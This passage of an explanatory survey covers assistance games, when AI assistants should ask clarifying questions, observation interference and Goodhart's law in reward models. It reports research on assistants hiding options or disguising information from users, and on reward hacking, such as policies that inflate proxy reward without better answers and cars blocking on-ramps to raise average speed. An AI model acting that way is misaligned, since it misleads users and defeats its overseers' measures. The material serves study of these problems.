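| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested it with real people. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too tall and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

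This is good evidence that a machine can plan well when there are an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about learning human values, because every goal was an exact plan in the game's terms, and during training the program could check its predictions against the real plan. The comparison also left out training on human ratings, a central part of how developers train language models, because it didn't fit the game easily.

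Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models in which one model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user. But it could still gain by fooling the judge, so the approach depends on how well the judge can tell whether the task is done.

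### Reading an action as a signal

In some games, a robot can learn the goal from a single action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build a structure out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human wants either a wide structure, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

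A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if alone. Someone who wants the wide structure must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one could place either block first. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide structure, then after it sees a block at the side its new probability is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

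If b is 0.2, this comes to only 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall structure is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. A human who wants the wide structure cannot get it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, however rational the robot thinks the human is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human has thought about how such a robot would react. Someone who wanted the tall structure would then place the top block first, because that leaves no doubt. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants the wide structure, with a probability that approaches 1 as the human's assumed rationality increases. They prove that this reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the human. Computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.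 Many tasks won't meet these conditions, and the method doesn't yet cover cases where one action fits several goals.

It can also backfire if people aren't trying to send signals. Suppose b is 0.2 and is accurate. The ordinary robot always builds the tall structure, so it is right 80% of the time. The new robot is always right with people who choose their moves as signals. But among people who don't think about signals, half of those who want the tall structure will place the side block first, and the robot will then build the wrong thing. It is right only 60% of the time with this group, so it does better overall than the ordinary robot only if more than half of its users send signals.

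Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control even if its assumptions about them are wrong. Someone who gets the wide structure from it by accident can learn to place the top block first next time, but someone who wants that structure can't get it from the ordinary robot, however much they learn.

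## When it pays to find out more before acting

An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can guess or ask. Asking takes the person's time, so the assistant needs a way to judge whether the answer is likely to be worth that time. The warden has the same problem with the sonar survey, which costs money and may be wrong.

The standard tool for deciding whether to find out more before acting is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something first, not counting the resources spent learning it. The sources usually cited for it are a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

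### What the survey is worth

Without further evidence, the warden leaves the fish alone, which has an expected utility of 6. If the warden knew the true condition of the fish, they would leave healthy fish alone, for a utility of 10, and restock a depleted lake, for 8, so the expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Knowing the condition is therefore worth 3.2, all of which comes from the depleted case, where leaving the fish alone yields nothing.

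The survey is right only 80% of the time, so it is worth less.

| Report | Probability of report | Probability fish are healthy | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 0.56 | 0.86 | Leave alone | 8.57 |
| "Depleted" | 0.44 | 0.27 | Restock | 6.91 |

The average is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 6.91 = 7.84, so the survey is worth 1.84, and the warden should buy it only if it costs less than that. A survey that was right 60% of the time would be worth 0.48. One that was right 52% of the time would be worth nothing, because the warden would leave the fish alone even after a "depleted" report.

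### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

None of these values is negative, because the warden can always ignore the report. Schwarz gives a short proof. Let E_k be the possible answers to a question and A_j the possible actions. The agent can act now or learn the answer first:

Act now: max_j Σ_k P(E_k) × EU(A_j | E_k)

Learn first: Σ_k P(E_k) × max_j EU(A_j | E_k)

An agent that learns the answer before acting can choose a different action for each possible answer, while an agent that acts now must choose a single action to cover them all. Learning first is therefore at least as good on average, because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

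Philosophers usually credit this result to a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had reached it in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

The proof assumes that the agent will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action. It also assumes that learning the answer doesn't change what any action is worth, which isn't always true. For example, someone who asks whether their friends are planning a surprise party may spoil it.

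The agent must also be allowed to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can harm an agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one, if the agent has to act on that information. The lake gives a simpler example. Suppose a regulation requires the warden to restock after every "depleted" report and to leave the fish alone after every "healthy" one. A survey no better than a coin toss would then lower the warden's expected utility from 6 to 5.8.

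Information can also be harmful because of how other people respond to it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses games in which a player would prefer a noisier signal. Suppose ten householders plan to share the cost if one of their houses burns down. If they all learn in advance which house will burn, the other nine have no reason to take part, and the group loses insurance that everyone had wanted.

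### Information gain can favour a useless question

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. At the lake, one survey reduces the warden's uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.70 on average, a gain of 0.27 bits. If the fish belong to one of eight equally likely species, a DNA test that identifies the species gains 3 bits, about eleven times as much as the survey. But the test has no value for the warden's decision if the warden would treat every species the same way.

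*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking robot that uses information gain. If someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the robot may consider both oatmeal and a parfait possible. It can distinguish between them by asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled. The robot asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. It made fewer mistakes than versions that relied only on the person's words or only on their actions.

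Information gain works well in a case like this because each goal calls for different help. But it would also make the robot ask about the sauce when the only job left was to boil the water.

The value of a question equals its information gain when the agent's only task is to state a probability for each possibility and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other tasks, information gain leaves out what the agent will do with the answer and how much a mistake would matter.

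### Deciding when an assistant should ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to assistants built on language models. Their method needs no training. At each turn the assistant does the following:

1. It states a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, restates its probabilities as if it had heard that answer, and finds the best action.
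4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question is still worth more than zero, it asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

They tested this on four tasks. The assistant had to identify an animal from 100 candidates, choose among 15 diseases based on real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". Identifying the right animal was worth 1, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10.

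The table gives results for GPT-4.1 on the first two tasks. Each score combines ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus a penalty for the questions asked.

| Method | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ask 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
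| Ask 20 about animals, 10 about diseases | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Asking 20 questions about each animal was slightly better when the penalty per question was low and much worse when it wasn't. The value-of-information method has the advantage that nobody has to find the right number of questions for each penalty. Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

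The value-of-information method also took account of the stakes. In one animal game, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it stopped after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident, and guessed correctly. A rule of asking until the model was 90% confident would have continued to the seventeenth question. In one diagnosis, the same rule would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value-of-information method asked four more and got it right.

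The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are weaker. Dong and colleagues emphasise their method's lead of 1.36 points over the best alternative at a cost of 0.05, but it lost by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10 and by 0.96 at a cost of 0.20. An appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same test, with a lead of only 0.26 at a cost of 0.05.

### Questions, answers and corrections

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden. Its method, REVOIR, lets users answer clarifying questions in their own words. It also accounts for the chance that a user will correct the assistant's wrong answer, which can make acting immediately an efficient way to learn what the user wants.

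To answer an ambiguous question, REVOIR has a language model write five guesses about what the user meant and score from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It rescales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities. It then writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer, and has the model rate that answer. It asks the best question if the expected rating, minus a penalty for long messages, is higher than for answering now. The penalty is zero up to a set number of words and increases beyond that.

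The first test used a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed more than once. A second model played the user and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answering immediately scored 0.495, while a version that saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. The methods that asked questions had little room to differ:

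| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Standard prompt to reason before each step | 3.8 | 0.541 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is asking fewer questions for a similar score. When users could correct its answers, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions.

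Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models would ask better questions if they reasoned for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with the standard prompt at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. All three are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

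In the second test, an assistant in a simulated kitchen had to prepare breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The table gives results with Llama-3.1-70B for people whose preferences hadn't appeared in any training data or examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Standard prompt to reason before each step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
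| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Two questions helped about as much as 22, but this result depended heavily on how REVOIR represented its belief. The results in the table come from a version that tracks the probability of each preference separately. A version that compared complete lists of preferences satisfied only 33–36% without examples, no better than the standard prompt. The 56% also isn't a fair comparison with always asking, because the always-asking method saw no examples.

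### Where the numbers come from

These assistants have to produce their own probabilities and utilities, which the lake example supplied for the warden. The theorem about free information doesn't help if those estimates are wrong, because it concerns only what an agent expects given its own beliefs.

Suppose a machine is 90% sure that the fish are healthy when the evidence supports only 60%. If the survey reported "depleted", the machine would still be 69% sure, which is above the break-even point of 57%, so it would leave the fish alone. It would therefore calculate that the survey is worth nothing, while the warden would calculate that it is worth 1.84. Similarly, an assistant that is confidently wrong about what someone wants is the least likely to ask, even though it has the most to gain from asking.

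Agents can also overestimate the value of asking a question. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the method of Dong and colleagues scored −0.96 with Gemini, while never asking would have scored about 0. They found that the models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases. They could check only the probability of each model's top guess, but the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the other guesses. REVOIR's weights are rescaled ratings, which may not behave like probabilities.

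Both methods also look only one question ahead. Suppose the warden has already had one "healthy" report and can buy further surveys whose errors are independent. One more survey is worth nothing, because a "depleted" report would only return the warden's probability to 0.6, which doesn't justify restocking. Two more are worth 0.53, because two "depleted" reports would justify it. A warden who considered only the next survey would never buy the pair, even at 0.1 each. This may partly explain why Dong and colleagues' method stopped too early on animals when the penalty for asking was small.

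Most users in these tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read finished conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user agreed with people in 72 of 89 cases, but it accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected. REVOIR's results held up when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies 20% of the time, such as "I don't remember exactly." That is somewhat reassuring, but a simulated user doesn't get annoyed or stop using the product. Both papers also assume a penalty for asking a question rather than measuring how people feel about being asked.

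Models were also used to grade the answers. When people preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the grading model in 41 of 57 cases, where chance would give about half. While planning, REVOIR uses a different rating, made without access to the correct answer, so a relevant but false answer may score highly.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results showed another weakness in the grading. When the model answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher than every method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from several versions of the story. The grader didn't deduct points for length or for covering meanings the user hadn't intended, so it would have rewarded this list even if the user wanted one name. Such a list is sometimes the best response, though, because it saves the user from having to explain.

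### When a helper hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find that an assistant that shares a person's goal should sometimes hide information from them, even if information is never harmful to an ideal agent. In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the assistant may each see only part of the world, and either may know things the other doesn't.

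The assistant often has a reason to reveal more. In one example, it installs software, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a record of the installation, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human should skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the human can run the experiment only when the software works, for an expected value of 0.5.

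Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or leaving things out. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons an assistant might interfere for the human's benefit.

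**The assistant knows something it can't tell the human.** A human asks for a list of the available versions of a program, but only the assistant can see which versions work with the human's other software. Suppose four are available and one works. A human who sees the full list has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, the human will choose correctly, without knowing that anything is missing. If the assistant could tell the human which version to use, it wouldn't need to hide the others. But in practice, explanations take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

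**The assistant wants to learn what the human prefers.** A human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose for the human between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which the human would want. It can make one of the two current computers look like a graphics machine and see which one the human picks. The human might lose a little on this choice, but the assistant learns something that matters more later. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if the human could state the preference or the two had agreed on a code for conveying it. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

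**The human makes mistakes.** One of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so its expected value is 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, choosing the better one with probability

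e^(βd) ÷ (e^(βd) + 1)

where d is the difference in value and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 1, someone who reads the summary chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. Someone who reads the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore show the summary. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error.

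### Judging the whole policy

The list of program versions seems to contradict the classical result, because the human does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by considering the assistant's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. If the human knows that the assistant always removes the incompatible versions, they can learn which versions are compatible from the shorter list, but not from the full one. Removing a version interferes with observations when considered as a single action, but the policy of removing exactly the incompatible versions does not.

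They prove that every partially observable assistance game has a best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If the assistant in a best pair does interfere, we can replace its policy with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The human can then add the missing noise themselves and act as before, much as the warden can ignore a survey, so the pair does no worse. The full proof also has to rule out an endless series of ever more informative policies.

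The result guarantees only that such a pair exists, and the human's part in it may be unrealistic. In the example with the two computers, the human would have to choose one as a coded message about graphics processors, even if they preferred the other. If people choose what they like best, the assistant may still do best by disguising the options, which counts as interference even when we consider its whole policy. The same is true of the summary and the manual.

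Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Real users rarely know an assistant's policy. A user who took the disguised computer at face value would be wrong about what was available.

In a simulation, a human chose among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human could see one number for each product, and the assistant could see the other number for some of them. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When the assistant had no information, hiding products only made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the human knew about it.

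When the human chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for the human, even if the assistant knew less than the human did. An assistant that underestimated people's judgement could therefore take away choices they would have made well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they are hiding something and let users override it. With the program versions, the assistant could say that three are hidden and provide a button to show them.

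## Why a proxy gets worse as it is optimised

However many questions an assistant asks, the answers are only evidence about what someone wants. Designers often turn such evidence into a single score and have a machine maximise it. The score is a proxy, an observable measure used in place of the intended target. By Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the target as the machine optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Several mechanisms can produce this effect, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

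### Picking the highest score

Suppose the owner wants to buy the healthiest of 100 new lakes and ranks them with a survey that gives each lake a score:

proxy = target + error

Suppose a lake's true health (the target) and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score (the proxy) is their sum, so it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring lake of 100 scores about 3.5. Because the target accounts for half of the variance in the scores, it also accounts for half of the top score on average, which makes that lake's true health about 1.8. That is much better than the average of 0 for a random lake, but an owner who expected 3.5 will be disappointed.

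In general, the expected target for a given score is

score × Var(target) ÷ (Var(target) + Var(error))

If the error has a variance of 4, the winning lake scores about 5.6, but its true health is about 1.1. The noisier survey gives a higher winning score but selects a less healthy lake.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an agent can correct for it with Bayesian reasoning. The owner only has to shrink each score using the formula. This doesn't affect the ranking if all the surveys are equally reliable, but it can if they aren't. For example, a score of 5 with an error variance of 4 gives an estimated health of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 gives 1.5.

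### Errors with heavy tails

When the errors are normally distributed, searching more lakes always helps. The highest-scoring of 10,000 lakes scores about 5.4 and has a true health of 2.7. But very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, and they may be more common in real surveys. Suppose one survey in 1,000 has a glitch that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to the score.

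| Lakes surveyed | Winner's true health, no glitches | Winner's true health, with glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

Among 10,000 surveys, about ten have glitches, and the top-scoring lake is almost always the one with the largest glitch. Its health is only average, because the glitches are unrelated to health.

These glitches resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed error can remove the whole benefit of selection. As the required score rises, the average target value among the options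 that pass falls back to the average of all options. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the target, that its tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense than the one above, and that the target's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and the target has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average target value without limit.

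El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal.

Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. They usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the language model's new and original behaviour. But suppose the original model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³, so its chance of getting one above 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average reward by about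 15, with a divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 0.001% achieves the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this increase would require a divergence of at least 112.

A language model could therefore get a very high average reward while staying almost unchanged and giving no better answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Clipping the rewards would rule them out, but a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no extra reason to avoid enormous losses.

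### When optimisation changes the relationship

In these examples, the relationship between proxy and target never changes, and selection favours large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and distinguish it from three other types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a large error | The winning lake had a lucky survey |
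| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme scores | The lakes with the most fish are so crowded that the fish are sick |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between proxy and target | Healthy lakes have clear water, so a warden adds a chemical that clears the water but doesn't help the fish |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | The owner pays for dead pike, so people start breeding pike |

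Extremal failures, like regressional ones, can come from selection alone, but shrinking the scores won't fix them. A pattern found in ordinary lakes may not hold in very crowded ones, either because the owner fitted too simple a curve or because a different process takes over.

Causal failures require someone to act on the system. An owner who buys lakes with clear water will get healthier fish than one who buys at random, but clearing a lake's water won't make its fish healthier. Taping over a sonar display is an extreme case, because it changes only the proxy. Adversarial failures require another agent, and they can make the target worse than if nobody had measured anything. The pike bounty is modelled on a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

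*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is reasonable, since Goodhart described a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, and in the regressional case the regularity holds. The distinction is still useful in practice, because more accurate surveys would solve the regressional problem but wouldn't help with the chemical or the pike.

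### Leaving things out

A proxy can perfectly measure everything it covers and still fail because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several attributes. People always prefer more of each, but increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource. A machine maximises a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

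They prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resource to raise one the proxy counts.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the service starts with low levels of both, and no attribute can go below 0.

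| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the process but a bad one after that, so the designers could easily conclude from the early results that it works.

An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. To prove that the true value falls below any given level, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that an omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a common reason such states are undesirable.

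The model's most important assumption is that the attributes compete, in the sense that lowering one never makes another harder to achieve. This excludes cases where the proxy depends on something it leaves out. For example, a machine whose only goal was more fish would have good reason to keep up the oxygen in the lake, even if its proxy didn't include oxygen, because fish need it. The model's conclusion therefore applies only to things that a machine can sacrifice for its proxy.

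One remedy is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, but the machine needs information about which attributes those are. Another remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, which in the example means changing it at the midway point. Updating is guaranteed to help only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

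### Measuring the decline in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained to predict the gold model's choice in each of 100,000 pairs of answers.

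Gao and colleagues optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. Most experiments used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

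Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down. Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at half the distance at which it returns to zero. For reinforcement learning, the fraction is about 37%. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

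Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less as they were optimised. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

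Gao and colleagues attribute the target's fall mainly to extremal failures. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the target would keep rising.

Heavy-tailed error is another possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in two open reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of over 13. They suspect that the error in reward models depends on the target.

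This kind of dependence can be harmful even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, large errors occur only for options whose target value is close to average, so a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre option. They say that the average target value approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter. It actually approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way stricter selection can't keep increasing it.

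*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the amount of data limits the gain. In their model, if M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

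√(min(log M, K))

They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

On this account, the divergence K should grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. With a lower K the developer misses possible gains, and with a higher K they risk over-optimising. Their experiment, like that of Gao and colleagues, used a model in place of people, and it only selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. Neither experiment captures the further gap between what people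 choose and what they want.

### Limiting the damage

Developers can collect new comparisons as the language model changes and train the proxy on the kind of answers it now scores. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very short rounds. Dividing the optimisation into rounds also doesn't reduce regressional error.

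Developers can also use an ensemble of reward models, like the one that made the watering robot cautious. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation.

### When a proxy is good enough

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on how far the optimiser will move from the behaviour for which the proxy was accurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the proxy score is a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature.

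| Answer | Usual probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality under the model's usual behaviour, and it correctly scores A above B. But a model that maximises the proxy will always give C, the worst answer.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit on how badly this can turn out. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, such as the model's usual behaviour. Then for any new policy,

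true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy, and it becomes very large if the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does.

Always giving answer A raises the proxy by 0.97 standard deviations, and χ² is 1.04, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55. The actual gain is 1.00. Always giving C raises the proxy by more, 1.25, but χ² is 49, so the formula allows a true loss of up to 2.4. The actual loss is 2.2. By this standard, a proxy is good enough for a particular change in behaviour if the gain on the proxy exceeds the square-root term.

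Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that penalises χ². In tasks with many steps, they calculate the divergence from how often each policy reaches each situation, because small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time led to dangerous glucose levels. The table shows the true reward in five tests, where higher is better.

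| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

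Every proxy tested was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty made the true reward worse every time. In the traffic test, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could move freely.

The table uses whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. Designers couldn't normally identify that strength because they can't observe the true reward. The χ² penalty performed well over a fairly wide range of strengths, but calculating the guarantee still requires an estimate of r, which requires some evidence about the true reward.

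*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes from a model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. In the same model, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on the present situation, however little information people can provide.

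Limits on optimisation also rule out good behaviour that is very different from earlier behaviour. In the pandemic test, the χ² penalty improved the true reward from −12.26 to −11.17, but a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65.

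## What a system learns from an evaluator who sees only part

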